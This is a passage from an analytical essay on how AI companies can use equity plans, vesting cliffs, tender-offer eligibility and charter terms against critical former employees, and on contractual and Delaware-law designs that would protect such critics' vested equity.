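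The rule has to apply to sale documents too. A buyer of shares reasonably wants the seller to confirm who owns them and supply tax details. But if the company is allowed to add other terms to those documents, a former employee who signed nothing on leaving can be asked to accept the same non-disparagement clause at the next tender offer.

The limit on amendments protects all the other terms. SpaceX's plan requires a holder's written consent to any amendment that impairs the holder's rights. But an amendment does not count as impairing those rights if the board decides, in its sole discretion, that "taken as a whole" it does not materially do so. A board could add a duty not to criticise the company, extend the deadline for exercising options in the same amendment, and conclude that holders were no worse off overall. The plan also lets the board correct any "defect, omission or inconsistency"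 in a grant agreement, and a board that regretted giving critics unusually strong protection might treat that protection as an inconsistency.

Consent should also come from each affected holder. If a majority can consent for everyone, current employees, who depend on the company for their jobs, may outvote the former employees whose rights are at stake. The company should not be able to make consent a condition of joining a sale.

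### Access to sales

A clause guaranteeing equal access to sales would have helped OpenAI's former staff most, but such a clause is easy to weaken. The word "eligible" was enough to weaken OpenAI's assurance of June 2024. A promise of the same price also allows very different limits on quantity, so a company could let current employees sell 5,000 units each and former employees 500. A proportional rule would instead let everyone sell the same share of what they offered, which would be half if investors wanted 100,000 units and holders offered 200,000.

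Some companies write exclusions into the sale documents. Russell told TechCrunch that a provision excluding people for cause from a tender offer sounded unusual. A former SpaceX employee said the company's terms "keep everyone under their control, even if they have left the company".

The guarantee should also cover mergers, because one limited to "tender offers" would leave a critic unprotected in what might be the largest sale. In a merger, SpaceX's board does not have to treat all holders alike, and it may cancel without payment any vested options that holders have not exercised by the closing date.

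Equal access cannot force a company to hold a sale. But a company that wants to keep one critic from selling must keep all its staff from selling, which is a considerable deterrent. Whether the company follows the rule in practice depends on who runs the sale.

### Who decides a dispute

Even strict terms are weak if the company has the final say on what they mean. Under SpaceX's plan, decisions that the board makes in good faith "will not be subject to review by any person". An employee would have to prove more than a mistake, as under Cantor Fitzgerald's clause. A promise that the administrator will act "reasonably" is only a little better, because a judge may then uphold a wrong decision if a reasonable board could have reached it. The guarantee should require the judge or arbitrator to decide the question afresh and give the board's view no special weight.

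A test must determine which disputes get this treatment, and someone other than the company should apply it. Under one workable rule, the holder need only show that they criticised the company or raised a concern in the two years before the decision. The company must then prove that it would have treated a holder who stayed silent the same way. This shifts the hardest part of the case, proving motive, to the company, which holds the records.

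Legal fees often decide whether anyone brings a claim. Suppose a company wrongly costs a former employee $200,000 by keeping her out of a sale. She has a 70% chance of winning. Her own legal costs would be $150,000 and the company's $300,000. If the loser pays both sides' costs, as OpenAI's exit contract normally required, her expected gain from suing is

0.70 × $200,000 − 0.30 × ($150,000 + $300,000) = $5,000

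Few people would risk losing $450,000 for that. If the company pays her fees whether she wins or loses, and bears its own, the expected gain is $140,000. These figures are hypothetical, but a good claim can easily be worth less than the cost of proving it. A clause that repays her fees only after she wins helps less, because she must first raise $150,000.

SpaceX's plan requires binding arbitration for every claim related to it, under an agreement that also waives class actions. Arbitration can be cheaper and quicker than going to court, but it is usually private, so other holders may not learn that one of them has won. A promise of a "neutral" arbitrator also gives the holder little protection if the company draws up the list of candidates, so the holder should be able to choose a court instead.

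### Statements, memos and contracts

A company can make any of these promises in a public statement, a memo to the people affected, or an amended contract, and how well the same wording protects employees depends on which it uses.

In a public post in May 2024, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, "nor will we do that if people do not sign a separation agreement" (reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). This covers people who refuse to sign. It doesn't clearly cover someone who signed and criticised the company a year later, though the post's next sentence, with its "full stop", suggests a broader promise.

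Nobody gave OpenAI anything in return for Altman's post, so it is probably not a contract. Courts can still enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and would be harmed by its withdrawal, a rule called promissory estoppel. A former employee who published criticism because of the post might win on this basis, but one who stayed silent would have little evidence of having relied on it. Delaware courts also require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. OpenAI could also withdraw the promise for everyone who had not yet relied on it.

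OpenAI's memo of 23 May 2024 to former staff is stronger because it went to identifiable people, who can more easily show that OpenAI expected them to rely on it. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI also notified current staff, but people who joined later never received the memo. OpenAI made the promise, but the power to cancel units was in the documents of Aestas, a separate company, so a careful guarantee would bind both companies.

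The part of the memo about non-disparagement raises a different issue, which is whether OpenAI ended the duty or only said it did not intend to enforce it. A release ends the duty, but a company can change its mind about enforcement. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was "releasing" former staff from the clauses, but thezvi objected that OpenAI had said only that it did not "intend to enforce" them. A former employee with much at stake would therefore want a signed release.

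When the non-disparagement terms in Anthropic's severance agreements drew public attention in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish responded for the company on LessWrong. AIWI reports that he said anyone who had signed the terms was free to say so. He also wrote that Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested equity and would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

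McCandlish's remark about vested equity describes Anthropic's past practice and is not a promise about future grants. The promise not to enforce gives more protection, because a former employee whom Anthropic sued over a safety warning could use it as a defence. But it leaves the rest of the agreement in place, and someone has to decide whether a given criticism concerns safety. McCandlish also suggested that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden it, and later reported that Anthropic had released them from the whole agreement. That release protects the employee much better than the general statement does, because it names them and ends their obligations under the agreement.

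Published policies have the same weakness as statements. In October 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which prohibits retaliation, but AIWI doubts that the policy's protections are legally binding. The January 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for saying explicitly that its agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0. These scores are useful evidence of what companies are willing to say in public, but they give equity holders no legally enforceable rights.

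Under an amended contract, the holder can sue for breach without proving reliance, and the company cannot withdraw the promise if the contract requires the holder's consent to changes. SpaceX's plan already allows the board to amend existing grants in the holder's favour. A board with that power could add a guarantee for everyone in one resolution, which may answer the objection companies sometimes raise that they can't renegotiate with thousands of people. Former employees may give nothing new in return for the guarantee, so the company could remove any doubt about consideration by having each of them pay a dollar.

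### Exceptions a company can defend

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping some conditions on vested equity. Otherwise, an engineer who sells the design of an unreleased model to a competitor could keep profiting from the company's growth. The company can sue, but lawsuits are slow, and the harm may far exceed what the engineer could pay. The Right to Warn letter accepts that companies may protect trade secrets.

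An exception for confidential information is risky because companies can define it broadly. OpenAI's exit contract treated its "philosophies" as confidential. An exception limited to trade secrets is narrower, because the law covers only information that derives value from being secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The company should recover equity only after a court has found deliberate theft or disclosure of a trade secret, and only up to the damages the court awards. Reports to regulators should never count as disclosure. Under these terms, an employee who publishes an opinion or describes a risk without technical detail would be unlikely to lose equity.

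Fraud justifies a similar exception. If someone faked the test results that caused their equity to vest, the company should get that equity back, but not equity the person earned honestly in other years. Companies must also be free to recover pay where the law requires it, as US securities rules do when they make listed companies recover some incentive pay from executives after correcting their accounts. The contract should limit this exception to "recovery required by law", because an exception for "any clawback policy the company adopts" would let the company set its own grounds for taking equity back.

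Settlements are harder to write rules for because an employee with a strong claim of harassment or unpaid wages may want to trade silence for money, and a complete ban would prevent that. OpenAI kept mutual non-disparagement clauses in force, presumably because it had bargained for them. But mutuality is poor evidence of real bargaining, since a company can add a token promise to any standard form. Better evidence would be a separate payment, a lawyer for the employee, and a real dispute to settle. Vested equity should not be part of the payment. Under the first Right to Warn principle, even a fair settlement could not prohibit risk-related criticism, so an employee who agreed not to criticize a bad manager could still warn about a dangerous model.

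### Unvested equity and the vesting cliff

All of these terms protect equity only after it has vested. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked there for four months and that staff must stay for six before any stock vests. He therefore left with no Anthropic equity. Unlike Kokotajlo, who risked losing equity he had already earned, Coxon gave up equity he would have earned by staying, so even the best guarantee for vested equity would not have helped him. He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so if he criticises the industry as a whole, OpenAI's documents matter more to his finances than Anthropic's.

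Anthropic's six-month wait is a vesting cliff, an initial period in which nothing vests. Walker (2025) explains in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* that start-ups have used a one-year cliff for decades to retain staff, with the first quarter of a four-year grant vesting at the end of the year. An employee with a four-year grant of 4,800 units who leaves after 11 months gets nothing under a one-year cliff, but would keep 1,100 units if the grant vested monthly with no cliff.

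A company has the most power over an employee just before the vesting cliff ends. By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI dismissed him shortly before his cliff and offered him the equity that was about to vest, worth close to $1 million, if he signed the exit papers. He refused. thezvi suspected that OpenAI had chosen the date to gain leverage, though the timing alone does not prove it. He also noted that OpenAI was at least offering Aschenbrenner something he did not already own. That makes a promise of silence easier to enforce than one made in exchange for units that had already vested.

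OpenAI cut its one-year vesting cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would end the cliff altogether, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). xAI had made a similar change that summer, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the change would let new employees take risks without fear of being dismissed before they received any equity. She probably meant ambitious projects rather than open letters, and competition for researchers explains the change better than any concern for critics. But the change also helps critics, because new hires now have some vested equity from the start, which a guarantee for vested equity can protect.

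A new employee can still lose most of the grant. If vesting has no cliff, 400 of the 4,800 units have vested after four months, and the company can stop the other 4,400 from vesting by ending the job. It may also be able to reduce vesting without ending the job. SpaceX's board, for example, can reduce future vesting in its sole discretion when an employee's hours fall.

A company could go further and promise that some units will vest early if it dismisses a critic. For example, six months' worth, or 600 units, might vest if the dismissal comes within a year of the criticism and the company cannot prove an independent reason. But an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could publish a complaint first and claim the units. Capping the amount and letting the company prove its reason would limit this abuse. Early vesting on dismissal would not have helped Coxon, who resigned, and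 few companies would agree to pay people for months they chose not to work.

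## Guarantees in charters and operating agreements

A board can often change an equity plan by itself. SpaceX's board, for example, can do so if it decides that holders are no worse off overall. Changing a corporation's charter, the founding document that sets out the rights attached to its shares, usually also requires a shareholder vote. A guarantee for vested equity would therefore be harder to remove from the charter than from the plan. It would also cover shareholders who never received a memo or negotiated a contract. Charters are on file with the state, so a departing employee could check the wording without asking the company. Holders can also enforce a charter in court, as the shareholder in the OnSolve case did.

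In one respect, though, a charter protects people less well than a contract that the company can change only with each holder's consent. If the company reserves the power to amend its charter, a majority can remove a right from people who voted to keep it. The Trade Desk, an advertising-technology company, reserves this power in a clause under which all shareholders' rights "are granted subject to this reservation" (Vice Chancellor Fioravanti, *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.*, 2024). A careful company would put the guarantee in both the charter and the grant agreements.

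### Amending a Delaware charter

Section 242 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* sets out the steps for a corporation that has already sold stock:

1. The board adopts a resolution that contains the amendment and declares it advisable.
2. The company calls a shareholder meeting and sends out the amendment or a summary of it.
3. Holders of a majority of all outstanding voting shares approve it, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If a class has its own vote, a majority of that class must approve too.
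4. The company files a certificate with Delaware's Secretary of State.

Only the board can propose a charter amendment, so employees cannot start the process. Repealing a guarantee takes the same steps as adopting it, so the majority that adopts it can later remove it. A charter can require a larger majority for repeal, and section 242(b)(4) then stops a simple majority from deleting that requirement first.

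### Votes by class

Section 242(b)(2) gives a class of shares its own vote on an amendment that would change its "powers, preferences, or special rights" for the worse, even if the class normally has no vote.

Delaware's Supreme Court reads those words narrowly. In a decision written by Chief Justice Seitz (2024), it upheld charter amendments that Fox and Snap had adopted without giving each class of shareholders a separate vote. The amendments limited shareholders' ability to sue over careless management. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the court held that the ability to bring such suits is an attribute of the stock but not a special right of the class. A company could argue that a general charter promise not to punish critics isn't a special right either. The promise is safer if the charter lists it among the rights of a particular class, for example as a right for each share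 to take part in any sale the company arranges.

Class votes belong to classes of shares, so former employees, who usually hold the same common stock as founders and current staff, have no separate vote unless the charter creates a class or series (a subdivision of a class) for them. Even a separate series may not be enough. Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Guidance on Approval of Charter Amendments* notes that lawyers have long debated whether an amendment with neutral wording triggers a series vote when it hurts one series more than others. Holders of vested RSUs have no vote until the company delivers the shares.

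### Former employees with 3% of a class

Suppose a company has 100 million common shares. Founders and allied investors hold 60 million, current employees 37 million and former employees 3 million. The charter guarantees equal access to share sales, and the board proposes to repeal the guarantee. The repeal needs just over 50 million votes, so the founders and their allies can pass it even if every current and former employee votes against it. Requiring a separate vote of the common stock as a class would not prevent this, because the founders and their allies hold most of that class.

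A higher threshold mostly gives power to current employees. If repeal needs 75% of the shares, the insiders need votes from 15 million of the 37 million shares that current employees hold, or about 41%. At 85%, they need 25 million, or about 68%. Former employees, who hold 3 million shares, can block the repeal on their own only if the threshold exceeds 97%. Otherwise, they need enough current employees to side with them.

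A separate class of shares would let former employees block repeal. If their 3 million shares form their own class and the guarantee is one of its special rights, repeal needs the votes of just over 1.5 million of those shares, and the insiders' 60 million shares do not count toward that total. The charter could move an employee's shares into this class when the employee leaves. If it also put current employees in the class, they could outvote the former employees, with 37 million of its 40 million votes.

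The company could also dilute the class. If the charter authorises 10 million shares in the class and only 3 million are outstanding, the board could issue the other 7 million to its allies. The charter therefore needs to limit who can hold the shares. Even then, the class decides by majority, so former employees who don't want to criticise the company might vote to give up the guarantee in return for a generous buyout. The few who do want to criticise it would then lose the guarantee as well.

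An outside party's veto avoids these problems. The charter could bar repeal without the consent of an independent trust, which might hold a single share with no economic value. It would then make no difference whether former employees held 3% or 0.3%. But the protection depends on who appoints the trustees, whether they care about the guarantee, and whether anyone can overrule them.

### Removing a guarantee by merger or conversion

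A company can remove a charter provision without amending its charter by merging into a new company whose charter lacks the provision, or by converting into a company governed by another state's law. By default, either step needs a majority of the outstanding voting stock. The class vote in section 242(b)(2) applies only to amendments, so in the example above the insiders could use a merger to remove the guarantee even if former employees had their own class of stock.

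The Trade Desk case shows that a supermajority requirement may not cover every way of changing a charter. The company's charter required a two-thirds vote to amend certain articles or adopt anything inconsistent with them. Its chief executive, Jeff Green, controlled about 49% of the votes. In 2024 the board proposed converting the company into a Nevada corporation, whose charter would conflict with some of the protected articles. A shareholder sued, arguing that the conversion needed a two-thirds vote. The court ruled that a simple majority was enough because the two-thirds rule did not extend to conversions. The shareholder had conceded that the rule would not have applied to a merger either.

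Investors already know how to close this gap. One charter in CapEdge, a database of company filings, requires the consent of 60% of the preferred stock for changes to that stock's rights, including changes by "merger, consolidation or otherwise". A guarantee for employees could use the same words and add "conversion". For companies incorporated before August 2022, a limit on mergers generally also covers conversions, but newer companies have to mention conversions explicitly. Some charters also contain a "no impairment" clause, which NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, a model charter for venture-backed companies, describes as a broad ban on circumventing the charter's specific terms. After the Trade Desk ruling, relying on general wording alone would be unwise.

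A conversion leaves the company's existing obligations in place, so a promise in a grant agreement survives even if the charter no longer contains it. Holders can also argue that a lawful step was unfair, because Delaware courts review directors' actions for fairness as well as legality.

### New restrictions on old shares

Under Section 202(b), as reproduced by FindLaw, a new transfer restriction binds existing shares only if their holder agreed to it or voted for it. If the insiders in the example voted to require board approval for every transfer, the rule would bind their own 60 million shares but not those of a former employee who voted no or abstained.

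The statute's list of permitted restrictions includes terms that force a holder to sell shares to the company, so section 202(b) should also stop a company from imposing a new forced buyback on shares it has already issued. The section does not help a holder whom the company excludes from a tender offer, because exclusion does not restrict the shares themselves.

Companies have ways around the rule. Many employees agree in their grant papers to follow the bylaws as later amended, and the company can argue that this counts as agreement to any new restriction. It can also argue that a restriction adopted in 2026 covers shares delivered in 2027, even if the employee's RSUs vested in 2024. There are few precedents, but Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Chancery Court Issues Opinion Offering Rare Interpretation Of Stock Transfer Restriction* (2017) describes one that favours holders. Phixios had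 tried to revoke a man's shares under its transfer restrictions, and the court found that the restrictions did not bind him.

A binding transfer restriction can void a sale of shares. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) warned would-be investors that any sale of its stock without board approval "is void and will not be recognized on our books and records". The restriction was in its bylaws and covered common stock, preferred stock and indirect interests, such as shares held through an investment vehicle. According to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 202*, someone who buys shares in breach of a valid restriction gets no title to them. A former employee therefore could not have transferred title to a willing buyer without the board's consent.

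Anthropic issued the warning before its stock-market listing and presented it as protection against invalid sales and fraud. There is no public evidence that it has refused a transfer because of something a holder said. Even so, a charter guarantee should also cover the board's decisions on transfers.

### Limited liability companies and OpenAI's conversion

A limited liability company (LLC) has an operating agreement instead of a charter, and Delaware law lets that agreement settle almost everything. It can remove the managers' fiduciary duties of loyalty and care to the company and its members, but not the implied covenant of good faith. It can also let the managers amend it alone. If it does not address amendments, every member must consent to any amendment.

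An LLC could therefore protect former employees better than a corporation does. Its operating agreement could require each holder or an outsider to consent to any change. In practice, the company writes the agreement, and at OpenAI the Aestas documents let the company redeem a former employee's interest at its sole discretion.

OpenAI's for-profit arm was an LLC until October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation and employees' units became stock. A public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Stockholders have the default protections of Delaware corporate law, including class votes and directors' duty of loyalty. But section 202(b) protects them only against restrictions that OpenAI adopts after issuing the new stock. Restrictions already in the new company's documents could bind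 that stock from the start if holders had proper notice.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have asked for more, because the restructuring needed their approval. In April 2025 more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, signed a letter urging them to intervene. Kokotajlo was one of the signatories. As *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) describes the letter, its demands concerned the nonprofit's control over OpenAI, not employee equity. The conditions the attorneys general announced that October dealt mainly with the nonprofit's control and safety oversight, and none is known to protect employees' vested equity.

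### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic has shown that an AI company can entrench a charter provision. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Stein-Perlman (2024) obtained the charter from the state and reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* what it would take to change the Trust's powers. From November 2025, the company would need either 85% of the general voting power or large majorities of several groups of holders, plus 75% of the board. With three of five directors chosen by the Trust, at least two of those three would have had to agree. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company could not turn the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares without the Trust's consent.

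No AI company is known to have given employees' vested equity this kind of protection in its charter.

The share structure Anthropic adopted for its listing would let the founders easily outvote other shareholders to remove an ordinary charter guarantee. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a holding company owned by the seven co-founders gets a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote, while the public buys Class A shares with one vote each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.7 billion in all. His figures imply about 17 billion shares in total, so the founders own about a tenth of the company but can decide most shareholder votes. The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three co-founders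 in the holding company.

If a guarantee were a special right of Class A, Class A holders would vote separately on repealing it, and the Class F share would not count. Former employees would still be a small minority of that class, alongside founders, investors and the public. The board would offer them a better chance of keeping the guarantee, because directors chosen by the Trust could refuse to propose a repeal.

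Employees also receive Class E stock, which votes only on limited matters and has no economic rights. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The stock is a poor safeguard for critics who have left. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that holders lose it if they join a competitor. The class as a whole is also likely to reflect the views of current staff.

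The Trust would be a natural choice to hold a veto over repeal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body, which would not be a drawback here. But Mowshowitz (2026) also notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. A veto meant to protect former employees would have to be exempt from that override, or the founders and current staff could remove it.

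## Independent control over who may sell shares

Even if a company promises equal access to share sales in its charter and in every grant agreement, a critic can still be excluded from a sale, because someone at the company draws up the list of sellers. One remedy is to give an outsider some of the decisions in a sale. A tender offer involves several, and some are much easier to hand over than others.

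### The steps of a tender offer

A tender offer begins when investors ask to buy a block of shares or the company decides to buy back some of its own. Either way, the board or one of its committees has to authorise the offer, according to *Structuring an Employee Tender Offer Program*, a guide by the law firm Carlton Fields. The board also picks the date, so it could exclude one holder by scheduling the sale for the month before her shares met a minimum holding period.

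The company and the buyers then agree on a price, usually close to what investors paid in the last funding round. A private company may pay some sellers less than others. Gunderson Dettmer's *Private Market Liquidity* (2025), which draws on 239 private tenders the law firm worked on, found more than one price in 8.5% of recent deals. Prices usually differed because sellers held different kinds of stock, but a buyer could also offer former staff a lower price.

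A company can exclude a critic most easily through the list of people eligible to sell. Current staff could sell in 87% of the deals Gunderson Dettmer studied from the 18 months to June 2025, and former staff in only 54%. Some companies let former employees sell only if they were laid off, which would exclude anyone who resigned in protest, as Kokotajlo did. *Tender Offers*, the firm's guide, says a company should expect to explain its criteria to the eligible sellers and perhaps defend them, but a person who isn't on the list may never see the explanation.

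Next, the company decides how much each person may sell. Most companies set a percentage of vested holdings, and the median in Gunderson Dettmer's data is 20% for current staff and 28% for former staff. Companies that admit former staff often want them to sell everything, because that leaves fewer small shareholders to keep track of. Many companies therefore don't set a lower cap for former staff than for current staff.

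Sellers then have at least 20 business days under US securities rules to read the documents and decide. In April 2026 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cut this minimum to 10 for private companies that buy their own shares and meet certain conditions, according to Goodwin's *SEC Shortens Minimum Tender Offer Period* (2026). Offers by outside investors in private companies still need 20. A former employee who finds that she is not on the list may therefore have only two weeks to do anything about it.

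Holders may offer more shares in a tender offer than the buyers want. Carta, which runs these sales, says in *A founder's guide to the tender offer* that the typical response is to cut every holder's sale by the same proportion. But a private company can give one group priority over another, as OpenAI has done.

### OpenAI's sales from 2021 to 2026

OpenAI held its first tender in mid-2021, a second between April and June 2023, and a third between November 2023 and March 2024. Former staff typically sold months after current staff, and in at least two rounds they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. People who had gone to competitors could not join the tenders and had to sell directly to OpenAI or to investors it had already approved.

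OpenAI gave its reasons for these tiers in an internal document that CNBC obtained. It separated current from former staff to avoid delaying the sale for current staff, and to learn how much they wanted to sell before it committed to terms for former staff. It put competitors' employees in a separate tender because the law required it to give all sellers in a tender certain information, which in the past had included unannounced deals with Microsoft. These are ordinary business reasons unrelated to criticism, but they don't explain why a former employee at a university, say, should have a limit one-fifth of a current employee's.

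OpenAI loosened these rules in June 2024. Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), a repost of CNBC's report, quotes the new policy that "all sellers (current and former service providers) will have the same sales limit". Former employees working at competitors could now join the tender. The one exception was that if holders offered more shares than investors had agreed to buy, OpenAI would put current staff first, and former staff might have to accept a "cutback".

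The exception could have applied in that December's SoftBank tender, because about 400 current and former staff held $2 billion of eligible shares and SoftBank wanted to buy at most $1.6 billion. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*, reported that every participant could offer up to $10 million. If the sale was oversubscribed, OpenAI would still let current staff sell that full amount but assured former staff of only $2 million.

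OpenAI did not break its June promise, because the same document had reserved this preference. The $2 million minimum may have been a later concession, since the report on the June document doesn't mention it. But the promise was weaker than it sounded, because in a heavily oversubscribed sale a former employee might again have sold $2 million while a current one sold $10 million, the same as the old limits. A proportional rule would have let everyone sell 80% of what they offered if all $2 billion had come up for sale. Goldman wrote her article a week before the offer closed, so it does not establish whether OpenAI cut anyone back.

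Later sales were much larger. In October 2025, more than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of stock, and about 75 of them reached a new limit of $30 million each, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, reported that the plan for that sale included former staff. A web page with no named author, *OpenAI Employees Cash Out $6.6B in Shares at $500B Valuation*, puts the amount OpenAI had authorised at $10.3 billion. If that is right, the sale was not oversubscribed, so the preference for current staff made no difference.

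In August 2026, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former staff with its own money, at a valuation of $852 billion. *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that the company did not look for outside investors this time. SoftBank wanted a larger stake in OpenAI, so it had every reason to accept shares from anyone, including critics. When OpenAI is the buyer, there is no outside buyer with an interest in letting a critic sell. Both recent sales admitted former staff, which shows that OpenAI no longer excludes them as a group, but not how it would treat a particular person.

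### Dividing an oversubscribed sale

Suppose investors will buy $100 million of stock, current staff want to sell $120 million, and former staff want to sell $40 million. Under a proportional rule, each seller's fraction is:

$100 million ÷ ($120 million + $40 million) = 62.5%

Current staff then sell $75 million and former staff $25 million. If current staff have priority, they sell all $100 million and former staff sell nothing. A guaranteed minimum, like the one OpenAI offered in December 2024, falls between the two. If the former staff are ten people who each want to sell $4 million, a minimum of $2 million each lets them sell $20 million in total.

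| Rule | Current staff sell | Former staff sell |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff first | $100 million | $0 |
| Current staff first, with $2 million guaranteed to each former employee | $80 million | $20 million |
| Proportional | $75 million | $25 million |

A proportional rule encourages people to offer more than they want to sell. Someone who wants to sell $1 million and expects a cut to 62.5% can offer $1.6 million. If many people do this, the cut gets deeper, and those who gave an honest figure sell too little. A company can avoid the problem by dividing the sale in proportion to each person's vested equity, up to the amount they offered.

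Putting current staff first in share sales is unfair to former staff, but it does not directly punish them for speaking. If OpenAI puts all former staff last, those who criticise it do no worse than those who don't. The rule gives current employees more reason to stay quiet. An employee who can sell $10 million now may be able to sell only $2 million in the next sale if she criticises the company and loses her job. A preference for current staff therefore gives a company some power over speech, even if it ignores what people have said when deciding who may sell.

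Allocation rules have no effect unless a sale is oversubscribed, and most sales aren't. Carta's *Tender-offer activity reaches a four-year high* gives a median subscription rate of 93.1% for the second quarter of 2026, so buyers in a typical tender could have bought more than holders sold. Anthropic's staff sale earlier in 2026 was also smaller than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, perhaps because employees expected a better price after a listing, according to 金融界. The eligibility list therefore matters more to a critic than the allocation rule.

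### Eligibility rules without discretion

The designs below combine ordinary tender practice with two existing bodies of law, and none comes from an AI company's own plan. The simplest is a published set of eligibility rules that allows no discretion. A holder could sell if her equity had vested by a certain date and she had held it for two years, and a formula would cap how much she could sell. Such rules would exclude vague conditions like the one in OpenAI's exit papers.

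Anyone could then check their own eligibility, and a company that wanted to exclude a critic would have to break a rule openly. But a company can also write a neutral rule in order to exclude a particular person. Suppose three former employees publish a critical letter in March. In April, the company limits its next tender to former staff who worked there for at least three years, which excludes all three. Gunderson Dettmer found minimum periods of service in 39% of recent deals, so the critics would struggle to show that the company adopted the requirement to exclude them.

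Publishing the rules long before each sale makes it harder for a company to exclude its critics. If a change takes effect only after 12 months, the company has to guess who will criticise it next year. However, a company may have good reasons to change its rules quickly, for example when a new investor insists on buying only one kind of stock. An outsider could have the power to approve urgent changes.

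### An administrator with power to decide

Most large tenders already involve an outside firm, but the company still decides who may sell. Carta says in its guide that it carries out the transaction while the company sets the rules, and its product page calls a tender "fully controlled by a company". Nasdaq Private Market, another platform, tells sellers that the company will specify who is eligible. If a company leaves a critic off the list it sends, the platform will not invite her.

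An independent administrator, rather than the company, would list who may sell shares. The administrator would need direct access to the company's share records, because the company could otherwise control the list by editing the file it supplied. The administrator would apply the published rules, calculate each person's limit and divide the sale among sellers if they offered more shares than buyers wanted. The company could object to a name only in writing, and the administrator would have the final say.

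The board would still decide whether to hold a sale and agree on its size and price with the buyers. It has good reason to keep these decisions, because Delaware law allows a company to buy its own shares only out of surplus (roughly the amount by which its net assets exceed its stated capital), and the board has to confirm that there is enough. Investors may also have a contractual right to approve the offer. Leaving these decisions to the board would do a critic little harm, since the size and price affect every seller.

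The company or the buyer could still block a sale that the administrator has approved. Many companies' shares carry transfer restrictions, so a company could accept a critic's place on the list and then refuse to approve her transfer. To prevent this, the tender terms should state that the administrator's decision counts as the company's consent. An outside buyer could also decline to buy from a particular person, perhaps at the company's private request, so the buyer has to promise to buy shares from everyone on the list.

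Who appoints the administrator matters as much as what powers the administrator has. A firm that hopes to run next year's tender offer will be reluctant to overrule the company that hires it. Appointing the firm for a single long term, with a fee fixed at the start, weakens its incentive to please the company. Holders of vested equity, including former staff, could choose the administrator from a shortlist, and the company could remove it only if a court found good cause.

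With precise rules, most of the administrator's work would be clerical, such as checking whether a unit vested before 1 January. An administrator is most useful when the company claims an exception, for instance by alleging that a former engineer stole trade secrets. If the grant agreement allows an exclusion only after a court has found theft, the administrator just has to ask for the court's ruling.

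### Appeals and other ways to sell

The company should have to notify everyone with vested equity of a tender offer, including those it considers ineligible, and tell those it excludes why. Otherwise, a former employee might learn of it from the newspapers after it had closed.

Appeals also have to fit the timetable. If the window lasts 10 business days, a holder might have three days to object and an independent arbitrator five days to rule. For cases that take longer, the company could hold back a small part of the sale, perhaps $2 million out of $100 million, or buy the holder's shares itself at the tender price if she wins later. It would have to wait until the tender closed to buy them, because SEC rules restrict a buyer from acquiring shares outside an offer while it is open, as McKinnon explains in *Ask a MoFo*. The holder should be free to refuse the old price if the shares have since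 risen.

A more automatic protection gives a holder excluded from a tender another way to sell. OpenAI's former arrangement for competitors' employees shows that a company can offer a second way to sell alongside a tender, though OpenAI still chose the buyers. Under a stronger version, exclusion would automatically lift the company's transfer restrictions on the holder's shares for a year, so she could sell to any buyer eligible under the securities laws. The company could reasonably object to having a competitor or a hostile government as a shareholder, so the terms might limit her to investors who had bought its stock before.

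Or an excluded holder could have a put option, meaning the right to make the company buy her shares at the tender price. If a company kept a critic with $2 million of equity out of a tender funded by outside investors, it would have to pay her the $2 million itself instead of letting the investors pay. Excluding her would gain the company nothing, so it would have little reason to try. The company would never have to pay anyone if it followed its own rules, and no one would have to prove why it excluded her.

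### The all-holders rule

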